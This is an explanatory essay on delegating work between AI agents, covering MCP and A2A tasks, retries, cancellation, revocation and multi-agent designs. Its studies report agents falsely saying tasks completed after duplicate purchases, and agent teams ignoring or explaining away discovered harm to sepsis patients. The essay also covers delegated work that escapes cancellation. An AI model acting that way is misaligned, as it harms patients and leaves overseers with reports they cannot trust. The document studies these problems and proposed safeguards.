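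The task's history won't settle such questions either. The vendor's agent decides which messages to store there, and the specification warns that messages are not a reliable way to deliver critical information.

Vendors can provide more evidence through extensions, which are optional additions to the protocol that an agent lists in its card. The specification gives the example of a citation extension, which a research agent uses to attach the title, authors and relevant text of each source to its report. A route planner could similarly attach the time and origin of its traffic data. The recipient would still have to rely on the vendor's account unless it could check the data with the supplier, but it would at least have a specific claim to check.

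### Could the route planner be a tool?

Developers disagree about whether delegation needs a separate protocol. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *Agent protocols like A2A, are they really needed*, describes two camps. One would present an agent as a tool through MCP and avoid the complexity of A2A. The other would keep MCP for tools and data and use something else between agents.

SynapBus's *Why We Use MCP for Agent-to-Agent Communication (Not Just Tools)* (2026) argues for using MCP between agents because agents, like tools, are endpoints that accept structured requests and return structured responses. It argues that a team that adds a second protocol because agents seem special may over-engineer its system before releasing anything.

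Arcade, a company that hosts MCP tools, makes a similar argument based on who owns the agents. If one team runs all of them, a simple loop in its own code can pass work from one to the next, and A2A would add a message format and a discovery process that the team doesn't need. Arcade also argues that A2A depends on agents proving their identity to each other, and that the industry hasn't agreed on how. Signed cards are one of several competing approaches, and most products use none of them.

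MCP's mid-call questions and its Tasks extension strengthen the case for wrapping an agent as a tool. Arcade says the Tasks extension in particular leaves fewer reasons to use A2A.

The sample card also gives some support to this view. One of its example requests is a structured record with the coordinates of the start and destination and the preference `avoid_ferries`. An MCP tool could take almost the same inputs, and its schema would let the calling agent catch a missing destination before sending the request. In *A2A vs MCP*, Demian describes a "search agent" that takes a query and returns results but doesn't remember anything, make decisions or object to what the caller asks. Demian considers this a tool, and a basic route planner would probably fit the same description.

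The best argument I can find for the other side is in *Agents are not tools*, a post on Google's developer forum.

The post starts with the point that a tool call is either working, finished or failed, however long it takes. It then gives the example of asking an agent to update a customer's address. The agent might find that the system stores only email addresses, that the customer must first prove where she lives, or that any account with an address also needs a phone number.

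In each case, the agent has started the job but can't finish it yet. If the customer never sends the proof, the job may never finish. An error is a poor way to report this because it ends the action, and the next call starts a new one. The caller might also change the goal while the agent is working. The post concludes that a tool is a limiting case of an agent, suitable only when the caller never needs to resume an interrupted job.

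The post compares these interruptions to GOTO, a programming instruction that jumps to another part of a program and may never return. Programmers learned to restrict GOTO to a few places, and the post recommends restricting interruptions to the boundary between agents so that tools stay predictable. The comparison also supports the opposing view, since programmers are usually advised to avoid GOTO when a simpler structure will do.

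Google's *Agents at Scale* gives a weaker reason to keep the two apart, which is that tools are stateless and perform single functions. The basket in the MCP shop example is a counterexample, because it lets tools support work that depends on earlier steps.

For the original route request, wrapping the agent as a tool loses very little. The planner supplies two places and a preference, and gets back a route. Even the accident on the freeway doesn't change much, because the tool could return both routes with their times and tolls for the planner to choose from. If the tool instead returned an error to ask about tolls, the planner could call it again with an answer and lose only a few seconds of computation.

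Refusals are harder to handle well when an agent is wrapped as a tool. The tool can return a sentence saying that it won't plan a route for the tall lorry, but the planner's model then has to recognise this as a refusal. A2A has separate states for a rejected task, a failed task and a request for input, and each state has the same meaning for every vendor. Ordinary code can respond to these states without interpreting a sentence, which is useful when the planner has never dealt with the vendor before.

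The case for A2A is stronger if the vendor's agent has to plan a day of deliveries for a van. A customer might cancel while the agent is working, the agent might need to ask whether a late delivery is acceptable, and the dispatcher might want to follow the same task from another program. A developer could build separate tools to start the plan, change it, answer questions and check its status, and MCP's Tasks extension would provide part of this. But the developer would still have to invent some of the rules that A2A already has, and other companies' agents wouldn't be built to follow them. Even with A2A, the vendor's agent can reject changes during a task.

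Both sides have commercial interests in the dispute. Arcade and SynapBus build on MCP, and Google created A2A. Arcade reports that businesses use A2A far less than MCP, but it gives no usage figures for A2A.

They also disagree less than they appear to. Arcade recommends A2A when different teams or companies own many agents, and the A2A Project, like Jones and Blount, accepts that an agent could offer some skills through MCP. Example Geo Services could reasonably use the same agent to offer single routes as an MCP tool and delivery plans through A2A.

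## A long job sent through both protocols

An analyst at a ferry company asks her AI assistant for a report on battery-powered ferries. The assistant gives the job to an outside research agent, which spends about twenty minutes searching for sources, buying a market data set for 40 euros and writing the report. The company that runs the agent offers it both as an MCP tool and through A2A, so the assistant can send the same job either way. The research agent chooses the steps in both cases. The main differences are how the assistant waits and what it can do if something goes wrong in the meantime.

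### One open call

In the simplest version, the assistant sends the request and keeps the connection open until the report arrives, unless network equipment closes it first. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), a benchmark for agents in business workflows, uses a test system in which the MCP proxy times out after 300 seconds and model requests time out after 600 seconds. The software retries up to five times after certain server errors, including gateway timeouts.

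With a limit of 300 seconds, the assistant would get an error after five minutes, when the research agent still had fifteen minutes of work to do. Suppose the assistant's software then retries five times without a pause, and each request starts a new job. The research agent would start jobs at minutes 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25. It would finish the first report at minute 20, but its connection would have closed at minute 5. The assistant would give up at minute 30 with no report, and the last job would run until minute 45. By then the research agent might have bought the data set six times, for 240 euros.

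When a request times out, the caller doesn't know whether it succeeded. *OpenAgenet* (2026), a design for infrastructure that connects agents, therefore recommends that callers use the original request's identifier to check on it before they resend anything that could have side effects. A plain MCP call doesn't offer a way to do this.

The assistant could look for indirect evidence, such as a new order in the research company's purchase history. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how well agents do this. It tested nine recent models in 25,930 runs on simulated services that sometimes failed, where the models had to charge customers, publish posts or send emails. In some runs, the service carried out the action but its confirmation got lost. The best models, when told to do everything exactly once, checked first and duplicated the action in only 0.5% of these runs. When the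 original request was still in progress, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs.

Better models won't fully solve this. Suppose one purchase request never arrived, while another is stuck in a queue and will go through in an hour. Until then, every check finds no purchase in either case. An assistant that eventually retries the first request will also retry the second, and buy the data set twice. Li proves that checking can't prevent this unless the caller knows the maximum time a request can stay in progress. A long research job is especially prone to this because there is no report to find for twenty minutes.

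Waiting longer before the check helps somewhat. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that assumed a maximum of one hour got 84% of runs right, but the average run took about 50 simulated minutes.

An idempotency key works better. This is a unique label that the caller attaches to a request and repeats on any retry, so that the service carries out the action only once. When Li changed the simulated services to accept a key on every action that needed one, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused a delayed request's original key caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key out of their first attempt or created a new one for the retry.

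The study introduced the faults on purpose, so its rates don't show how often duplicates occur in practice. But in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task, so the analyst probably wouldn't learn about the second data set until the bill arrived.

### The job as an MCP task

MCP's Tasks extension avoids the long open call by letting a server reply with a task and deliver the result later. Under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the ferry job would run like this:

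1. The client calls the research tool and states in the request that it supports the extension.
2. The server creates a task and returns its identifier, its state, a time to live and a suggested polling interval.
3. The client sends `tasks/get` at intervals to ask for the current state.
4. If the research agent needs to know whether to include hybrid ferries, the next reply contains the question, and the client answers with `tasks/update`.
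5. When the report is ready, the next reply to `tasks/get` contains it.

The server must not return the task's identifier until a query with that identifier would find the task. The specification recommends that the client save the identifier to permanent storage. If the analyst's laptop crashes at minute 8, the assistant can restart, read the saved identifier and still collect the report at minute 20.

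A task has one of five states:

| State | Meaning for the ferry report |
|---|---|
| `working` | The server is processing the request |
| `input_required` | The server needs an answer from the client |
| `completed` | The tool has returned a result, which may be an error message |
| `failed` | An error at the level of the protocol ended the call |
| `cancelled` | The call ended early because of a cancellation |

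A completed MCP task may not have succeeded. If the research tool finds no data and returns that as an error, the task still counts as completed, so the client has to read the result to learn whether it succeeded. MCP also has no equivalent of A2A's rejected state for an agent that declines the job.

The time to live starts when the task is created, not when it finishes. *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) demonstrates the extension with a simulated report that takes 30 seconds, a time to live of five minutes and a polling interval of one second. That time to live would be too short for the ferry report, because the server could mark the task as failed and delete it at any point after minute 5. With a time to live of one hour, the assistant would have forty minutes to collect the finished report. The server can change the time to live and the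 polling interval while the task is running.

The server alone decides whether a call becomes a task. A client can't ask for one, and a client that has declared support for the extension must accept either a task or an ordinary result. The server must not send a task to a client that hasn't declared support, and returns an error if it can't do the job any other way. This makes sense because the server usually knows better how long the work will take, but it also means the research company decides how the assistant waits.

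In the experimental version of November 2025, the client asked for the task. Vaswani describes other problems with that design. The client and server had to check for support at several levels. If the server had a question, the client had to stop polling and hold a connection open until the question was answered, even though tasks were meant to make such connections unnecessary.

The July release of MCP lets any copy of a server answer any request, but a task's state may be stored with only one copy. The client must therefore put the task's identifier in a header so that the network can route the request to the right copy. Operators may still need this routing for long calls, even if they no longer need it for short ones.

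A small risk of duplication also remains. If the connection breaks after the server creates the task but before the client receives its identifier, the client can't check on the task and may start another. This risk lasts perhaps a second instead of twenty minutes, but a tool that spends money should still accept an idempotency key.

### The job as an A2A task

The A2A specification is inconsistent about whether sending a message blocks by default. Its description of the operation requires the call to return immediately, and a later passage on asynchronous processing is consistent with this. But under the passage on execution mode, the call blocks unless the caller sets `returnImmediately` to true.

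The passage on execution mode should take precedence because it defines the setting, which would have no purpose if every call returned immediately. Google Cloud's *SendMessageConfiguration* describes the setting the same way, and its *Method*, the reference for one of Google Cloud's A2A services, calls the operation "a blocking call". Ghumare reports that the default surprises almost everyone who builds a first client. If the assistant leaves the setting out, it sends the ferry job as one long open call again.

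If `returnImmediately` is true and the research agent creates a task, the assistant gets an identifier straight away. It can then follow the task by polling, streaming or webhooks.

Polling means asking for the task's state at intervals. It works even if the assistant is behind a firewall that blocks incoming connections.

With streaming, the assistant opens a connection and the research agent sends updates over it as they occur. The agent must send them in order. Several programs can watch the same task, so the analyst could also follow it on a dashboard. If the connection drops, the task continues. The assistant can subscribe again, and the first event on the new stream gives the task's current state, but the assistant may have missed messages in between. If the task has already ended, the assistant can't subscribe again and would have to fetch the final state with an ordinary request.

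Some A2A services don't support this kind of reconnection. Clix warns in its documentation that its subscribe operation sends a single snapshot and closes the stream. A client that treats a closed stream as the end of the task would stop following a job that is still running.

With a webhook, the assistant gives the research agent a web address to send updates to. Neither side has to keep a connection open, but each has to be careful about the other, because the research agent sends requests to an address that somebody else chose and the assistant's server accepts messages from the internet.

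The research agent should reject addresses on private networks, or a malicious caller could use it to reach machines inside the research company. The agent must also include the credentials the caller gave it for this purpose. The specification recommends waiting 10 to 30 seconds for a reply and retrying at growing intervals if delivery fails. It allows the agent to give up after repeated failures.

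The assistant's server must check those credentials, or anyone who discovered the address could announce that the report was ready. It must also check that the update concerns a task it started. The specification requires this check in one section and only recommends it in another, so developers should treat it as required. The server must acknowledge each update and should expect duplicates. If the "completed" notice causes the assistant to email the report to the company's board, a duplicate should not trigger a second email.

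### Polls, streams and webhook calls compared

Polling for twenty minutes takes 240 requests at 5-second intervals and 20 at 60-second intervals. To compare this with the other methods, Ghumare assumes that a task produces four updates: at the start, after one second, 60% of the way through, and at the end. For the ferry job, the third update would come at minute 12.

Suppose the assistant is offline from minute 10 to minute 15:

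| Method | Traffic over twenty minutes | Delay in learning that the job is done | Effect of going offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open call | 1 request | Almost none | The assistant loses the answer and may start the job again |
| Polling every 5 seconds | 240 requests | Up to 5 seconds | It skips 60 polls, then gets the current state |
| Polling every 60 seconds | 20 requests | Up to 60 seconds | It skips 5 polls, then gets the current state |
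| Stream | 1 connection with 4 updates | Almost none | It may lose the message sent at minute 12, and has to reconnect |
| Webhook | 4 calls from the research agent | Almost none | It loses nothing if its webhook server stays online; otherwise it depends on retries |

These figures exclude the initial request and any reconnections. The polling rows apply only if the assistant saved the identifier and the research company kept the task.

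For a single job, 240 small requests add very little load. If the research company had a thousand such jobs running at once, polling every 5 seconds would produce 200 requests per second, compared with about 17 for polling every minute. With the longer interval, the assistant would detect the finished report 30 seconds late on average, which hardly matters after a twenty-minute wait.

A caller can also combine methods. The assistant could rely on a webhook but also poll every five minutes in case a notice gets lost. This would add only four requests, and a lost notice would delay the report by at most five minutes.

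### Finding a task again

If the assistant crashes before it saves the task's identifier, it can still find the ferry report by asking the research agent, through A2A, for a list of tasks in progress. The agent must return only the tasks that the caller has permission to see. A2A lets the agent decide how to determine this permission, which could depend on the user, the project or the whole company, among other things.

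MCP's experimental version also had a `tasks/list` method, but the July version removed it because, according to the Model Context Protocol project, the list "can't be scoped safely without sessions". A session let the server keep one client's tasks separate from another's. The July version has no sessions, and authorization is optional, so a server without a login might not be able to tell its callers apart. A list could then show the ferry company's tasks to a competitor. The extension instead requires identifiers that nobody can guess, and a server may let anyone who knows a task's identifier use that task.

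This is a good reason to remove the method from servers without logins. It is less convincing for a server that checks a token with every request, since that server could list tasks by account, much as A2A does. The removal protects callers from badly designed lists, but it also leaves an MCP client unable to collect the report or cancel the job if it loses the task's identifier.

### Asking the job to stop

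At minute 8, the analyst learns that her company has dropped the ferry project and tells the assistant to cancel the report. Both protocols let the assistant request cancellation but don't guarantee it.

An MCP server must acknowledge a cancellation request but doesn't have to stop the work. The task may stay in the `working` state and may still reach `completed`. The client may delete its record of the task as soon as it sends the request, but then it may never learn how the task ended. An A2A agent replies with the task's updated state or an error.

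Promising more would be hard, since the research agent may be halfway through a purchase. But the assistant shouldn't tell the analyst that the job has stopped if it has received only an acknowledgement. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends waiting for confirmation before reporting a cancellation as complete, and checking with the service before resubmitting work after an interruption.

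Even a report that the run has stopped can be wrong. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) ran small test programs on six widely used open-source frameworks for building agents. In every framework, at least one kind of tool could finish its action after the caller had seen the run cancelled. Often the tool was running on a separate thread that the cancellation didn't reach. Some frameworks had the same problem with timeouts, while one didn't allow a timeout on a tool it couldn't interrupt. The tests didn't measure how common these late actions are.

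The problem gets harder when the work spreads across companies. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe a caller that receives a successful reply to its cancellation request, revokes its token and sees its own process exit. But a remote queue has already accepted a message that another worker can still use to turn a reservation into a final transaction. In the ferry case, the research agent might have reserved the data set at minute 7 and left the payment to a separate program. The caller's three observations would be correct, but it couldn't tell from them whether that program would still make the payment.

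The other worker may also be doing legitimate work for another customer, so shutting it down isn't necessarily the answer. Zhu and Wang propose a "fence" at each service that can still take a protected action. This check rejects any new action that relies on the withdrawn authority but lets other work continue. In their tests, a delayed action still went through after a cancellation alone, or when they withdrew the authority without adding a fence. The service rejected the action when they withdrew the authority and added a fence. The tests used 17 simulated cases with no outside providers, so they support the logic of the design more than its practicality.

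The fence also works only if every company involved cooperates. Zhu and Wang conclude that an opaque service can't help prove that the work has stopped unless it offers a reliable status query, a fence, an expiry time or a final receipt. A2A agents are opaque by design, so the ferry company would often have to record the result of a cancellation as unknown.

### Changed permissions and missing callers

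Suppose instead that the project goes ahead, but at minute 8 the ferry company withdraws the analyst's permission to buy data. The research agent checks the assistant's authority whenever the assistant sends a request. But when the agent buys the data set at minute 12, it is acting on a request it accepted at minute 0, so it may not check again.

Revoking the assistant's token could make things worse, because the research agent should then refuse the assistant's requests to cancel the job as well as its polls. The job would continue, and the assistant could neither monitor nor cancel it. It is probably safer to cancel the task first and then revoke the token, although this leaves the assistant's authority in place slightly longer.

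A better solution is to check again just before each important action. *Nexus* (2026), a system for running agents in the cloud and on other devices, does something similar for queued requests. Before the next turn starts, it rechecks the authority behind that turn and the funding or price. Such a check at minute 12 would have prevented the purchase. The research agent could also pause and ask for permission.

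A task can also outlast its caller. If the analyst's laptop breaks and nobody restarts the assistant, the research agent will normally keep working, because asynchronous tasks are designed to survive a lost connection. MCP's time to live lets the server discard the task's record but doesn't require the work to end. When Smith's contractors stopped work, they also stopped their subcontracts, but A2A's rules for cancelling a task include nothing about work that the receiving agent has passed on to others.

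If the ferry company ran both agents, it could shut both down. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), points out that an organisation loses control over the whole system when it shares an environment with other organisations' agents. The ferry company can stop its own assistant but can only ask the research company to stop the job.

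It can limit the damage in advance with a credential that expires unless the caller renews it. If the credential expires too soon, the research agent might lose the right to buy the data set because the analyst closed her laptop for a few minutes. A thirty-minute limit would cover the expected twenty minutes, and an abandoned agent couldn't use the credential to buy anything after that, as long as the data seller checks it at the time of sale.

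## Subagents working under one lead agent

The ferry company could only ask the research company to stop its agent. When one company runs all the agents on a job, it can watch, redirect and stop each of them itself. Usually, a lead agent splits the job, starts and directs several subagents, and assembles the results.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, published in June 2025, describes the agents behind Research, a feature of its assistant Claude that searches the web and the user's own documents. A job runs like this:

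1. The lead agent works out a plan and saves it to a separate memory. Its context window, the text it can take in at once, holds 200,000 text tokens, and anything beyond that may be lost. (Text tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write. They have nothing to do with access tokens.)
2. The lead agent writes instructions for each subagent and starts three to five of them at once.
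3. Each subagent searches, judges what it finds and adjusts its next search.
4. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether it needs more. If so, it can start further subagents or change its plan.
5. A separate citation agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

A subagent depends heavily on its instructions because it works in its own context window. Anthropic found that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. At first, the lead agent wrote short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". In one case, a subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

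The lead agent also has to judge how many subagents a question needs. Early versions of Anthropic's system started 50 subagents for simple questions. Anthropic then added rules of thumb to the prompt: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

The lead agent receives the subagents' reports, but Anthropic can see much more of their work. When users complained that the agents missed obvious information, its engineers couldn't tell whether the searches were bad or the tools were failing, so they added tracing that records how the agents work. A company that gives a job to another company's opaque agent can't add this tracing.

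### The gain, the bill and the wait

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split the companies among its subagents and found the answer, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

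Anthropic's multi-agent systems also used nearly four times as many text tokens as its single agents (about 15 times as many as a chat, compared with about 4 times). On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in scores. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work mainly because they use enough tokens to solve the problem. The 90.2% gain therefore reflects both dividing the work and using more tokens, and a single agent given as many tokens might have closed part of the gap.

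Working in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, but the lead agent had to wait for every subagent in a set to finish before continuing. Suppose four subagents are looking up board members. If three finish in two minutes and the fourth takes twelve, the lead agent waits twelve minutes. If one subagent finds a page listing every board after one minute, the lead agent can't tell the others to stop.

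### Lead agents in late 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, no longer works this way by default. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, as of November 2026, subagents run in the background while the main agent carries on, and the main agent gets a notice when each one finishes. The main agent can also send a subagent a correction while it works.

Subagents can start other subagents, up to three layers below the main conversation, and the main agent can't start another while 20 are running. The software enforces these default limits, so unlike the rules in the Research prompt, they don't depend on the model's judgement. A subagent that starts others usually waits for their reports, so the same bottleneck can recur in the lower layers.

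Most subagents start with an empty context and a message from the agent that started them. A "fork" instead inherits the whole conversation, which is useful when a summary would leave out too much.

Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes two other arrangements. In an agent team, which is still experimental, the members share a task list and message each other directly. In a dynamic workflow, a script holds the plan and runs the subagents, so the plan doesn't depend on the model's decisions at each turn.

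Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, released in June, includes newer measurements. According to Digital Applied's summary, *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), teams whose subagents reported whenever they were ready reached 93.3% on BrowseComp and were faster than teams whose lead agent waited for every subagent. Three agents finished 2.2 times as fast as one, five agents 2.7 times as fast, and ten agents no faster than five.

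The time savings came from hard problems. On problems that a single agent solved in fewer than half of its attempts, the team cut the total time by a factor of 4.4. On easier problems, the typical team ran at 0.8 times the speed of a single agent because its agents had to coordinate.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5 is better at delegating to subagents without being told to. Some of the prompt rules from 2025 are probably unnecessary now, and the 90.2% gain was measured on models that Anthropic has since replaced several times.

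### One refund, handled two ways

In Research, only the lead agent answers the user. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software library from March 2025, also lets an agent give the conversation to another agent, which OpenAI calls a handoff. Willison, in *OpenAI Agents SDK*, notes that the first agent treats the second "almost like a tool itself". Unlike a tool call, which returns control to the caller, a handoff moves control to the other agent.

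OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* gives sample code for a triage agent, a billing agent and a refund agent. Suppose a customer writes that the company charged her 30 euros twice on 3 August. She wants one payment back but says her bank may already have reversed it.

If the triage agent calls the specialists as tools, it asks the billing agent to list the August charges. The billing agent returns two charges of 30 euros. The triage agent then asks the refund agent to refund the second one, gets a confirmation number, and writes to the customer, who deals only with the triage agent throughout.

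With handoffs, the triage agent passes the conversation to the billing agent, which finds both charges and tells the customer. The billing agent then passes the conversation to the refund agent, which checks with the bank, makes the refund if it is still due, and replies to the customer directly. In OpenAI's sample code, only the triage agent has handoffs, so a developer would have to add one from billing to refunds.

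| | Specialists as tools | Handoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides the next step? | The triage agent between calls, a specialist during one | Whichever agent has the conversation |
| What can the triage agent see? | Its requests and the specialists' answers | Nothing further, unless the conversation comes back |
| Where does the check on authority take place? | At the billing and payment systems | At the billing and payment systems |
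| How does the triage agent wait? | Until each specialist answers | It doesn't, because its part is over |

When the specialists are tools, the triage agent can easily leave the customer's remark about her bank out of its request, and the refund agent may then pay her a second time. With a handoff, the refund agent can read the remark itself, unless the developer has filtered the history, but no agent reviews the refund agent's reply before the customer gets it.

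OpenAI recommends handoffs when a specialist should take over part of the work, and calling specialists as tools when a manager should combine the results. It also advises developers to start with one agent, because every split adds prompts and steps where someone has to approve an action. Within one company, the choice between handoffs and tools mostly concerns which agent answers the customer. The dispute over wrapping outside agents as tools also concerned refusals and questions between agents from different companies.

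### The argument over split context

Losing the remark about the bank is a small example of a problem that led Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, to reject multi-agent designs altogether. In June 2025, the day before Anthropic described its research system, Cognition's co-founder Walden Yan advised most developers against building multi-agent systems. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) gives the example of a team that has to copy Flappy Bird, a game in which a bird flies between green pipes.

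One subagent has to build the background and another the bird. The first misunderstands and produces a background like that of Super Mario Bros., while the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the one in the original game. Giving both subagents the original request might prevent this, but the bird and the background could still have different visual styles because neither subagent can see the other's choices.

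Yan concludes that agents should share the full record of their work, not only messages. He also argues that every action contains unstated decisions, and that agents that can't see each other's decisions will make conflicting ones. The simplest solution is a single agent that does everything in order. If the job gets too long for the agent's context window, another model can compress the history.

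jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), which reports on a session with Yan, compares splitting a task to a game of telephone. Anthropic uses the same comparison and suggests a partial remedy, which is for subagents to save their work to files and send the lead agent a reference. The lead agent can then read the original instead of a summary. This prevents some losses on the way back, but doesn't stop two subagents from choosing different styles.

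Cosine's *You Should Build Multi-Agents* replied that dismissing these systems now is like dismissing multi-core processors in 2005. The comparison partly supports Yan, because programs gain from extra cores only if programmers can divide the work into independent parts. Cosine also makes coding agents, so both companies were defending their own designs.

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, saw less disagreement between Cognition and Anthropic. According to a summary by Plushcap, LangChain argued that both companies cared mainly about giving agents the right context, and that reading is easier to do in parallel than writing. Two agents can read different websites without interfering with each other, but they may undo each other's work if they edit the same program. Anthropic had already conceded much of this, saying that most coding jobs had fewer parts that could run in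 parallel and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time.

By April 2026, Cognition was using multi-agent systems itself. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) reports that these systems work when several agents contribute ideas or checks but only one writes. He still considers large swarms of agents that negotiate with each other "mostly a distraction".

One of the successful designs goes against Yan's earlier advice to share everything. Cognition's review agent works best when it starts without any of Devin's context. It finds an average of two bugs in each set of code changes that Devin proposes, and about 58% of those bugs are severe. Yan suggests that models make worse decisions as their context gets longer, and that a reviewer that hasn't seen the user's instructions is freer to question them. Shared context seems to matter most for agents whose work has to fit together, but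 it can hinder an agent meant to catch mistakes.

Cognition also lets a manager Devin divide a large job among child Devins. The managers gave overly detailed instructions despite having little information about the code, and they treated the children as if they had all the same information as the managers. The children didn't pass on discoveries that the others needed. Cognition had to address each problem separately, and Yan says it is still working on all of them.

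Yan accepts that large teams of agents have produced impressive programs, including a web browser and a compiler, but notes that such projects have a simple test of success. A result in Anthropic's system card two months later fits this. Five agents writing code in parallel, each in its own copy of the project, scored 7.9 points higher than one agent at rebuilding software from its compiled form. Hidden tests determined whether the rebuilt software worked. Parallel writing is less promising when success is harder to test, such as when judging whether a bird matches its background.

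### When a team beats a single agent

These companies mostly measured their own products, on different tasks and with different budgets. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran a more controlled comparison. They tested a single agent against four kinds of team:

- independent agents, whose answers the software simply joins together;
- a lead agent with subagents;
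- equals who debate until they agree;
- a hybrid, with a lead agent and some direct messages between subagents.

They kept the tools and prompts the same and matched the maximum number of steps, so a team couldn't win just by taking more of them. The study first appeared in December 2025. An expanded version from 2026 covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. The table gives the single agent's average success rate and the relative change with two of the team designs:

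| Task | Single agent | Independent agents | Lead agent with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 63% | −11% | −1% |
| Fixing problems in software | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | −70% | −50% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among subagents. One can study news about regulation, another a company's official filings, and a third the effects on its operations, and the lead agent then combines their findings. Crafting a wall in Minecraft, by contrast, takes three steps in a fixed order: look up the recipe, place the stone, and craft the wall. When the lead agent gave one subagent the recipe, another the inventory, and a third the crafting, only the third was necessary, and the team used up its budget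 on messages.

The average change across all tasks and team designs was −0.3%, so a developer who adds agents without considering the task should expect about as much harm as good.

With the number of steps matched in the web experiment, a lead agent added almost nothing, and even the debating team gained only 9.2%. The models and questions were different from Anthropic's, but this result makes it more likely that much of Anthropic's 90.2% gain came from the larger budget. That budget may still be worth paying for if the answer is valuable.

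Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents tend to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because there is less room to improve. This threshold is rough, since their statistical model explains only a little over a third of the variation in results on data it hasn't seen, although it picked the best design for 87% of held-out combinations. The office tasks were an exception, as a team of debating agents did 5.6% better even though a single agent already succeeded on 63% of them.

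Kim and colleagues report that errors multiplied by 17.2 with independent agents and by 4.4 under a lead agent. These figures estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures, so they are weaker evidence for central control than they seem. The teams had only 1.1 to 1.3 times as many failed tasks as a single agent.

In application development tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that text token use per agent was lowest in teams of about eight. Total use kept rising as the team grew, so eight agents still used more tokens overall than four.

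### A manager, eight coders and a sepsis test

A team can complete its task and still behave worse than one agent would have. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager divided the program into eight parts, one for each coder. The coders shared a workspace but couldn't message each other.

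The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, which was impossible. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 each would cost an average of $1,445 per patient, even with no unnecessary treatment, so the agents had to choose between patients' lives and the budget.

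With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and at most 5 for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles, the agents had to choose between avoiding misinformation and attracting views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model alone, or a team on one task, is therefore weak evidence of how the team will behave on another task.

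Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else. The teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, so they often didn't discover that it missed patients. When an agent did discover this, it was more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or treat it as another agent's responsibility. Subagents should normally stay within the limits of their task, and Anthropic's research system depends on this. Here it allowed eight coders to each finish their part without anyone checking whether the program let patients die.

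Across the models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. The difference fell to 4 points after the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered the harm and tried to fix it. This is good evidence for their explanation, but another Claude model identified these behaviours from the transcripts, and it had information about how each run had ended. It did have to support its judgements with quotations. Also, on the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

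The researchers also tried several ways to make the teams behave more like a single agent:

| Change to the team | Effect |
|---|---|
| A group chat | Helped somewhat on sepsis with two models, but was unreliable overall |
| Review by other agents, with or without a focus on safety | Didn't reliably close the gap |
| Making every coder responsible for the safety of the whole program | Didn't reliably close the gap |
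| Requiring coders to report safety concerns to the manager | Didn't reliably close the gap |
| A safety document written by the manager | Helped a little, but inconsistently |
| One coder as safety lead, with power to change any file | Often worked, but not with every model |
| The safety document and the safety lead together | Worked most reliably |

Telling everyone that they are responsible still lets each coder assume that another will act. The safety lead has a clear duty and the power to carry it out. The document seems to work differently. It probably led the coders to make more cautious choices in their own parts, but it didn't make the teams test more or discover more harm.

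The combination brought every model's team back to the level of a single agent on the sepsis task. On the news task, an 8-point gap remained between the Claude Opus 4.6 team and a single agent. The researchers also had larger teams write consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful clients. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals scored worse on ethics than a single agent's. Adding an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command raised the teams' scores above the single agent's.

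Cognition had success with a review agent that looks for bugs. The reviews that failed here needed to catch a different kind of problem, because the sepsis program could be free of bugs and still sacrifice patients to save money.

The study covers only Claude models and treats the single agent's choice as the right one, although a team that kept costs down was also following one of its instructions. Still, a hospital that had tested the model working alone would have expected a much safer program than the team delivered.

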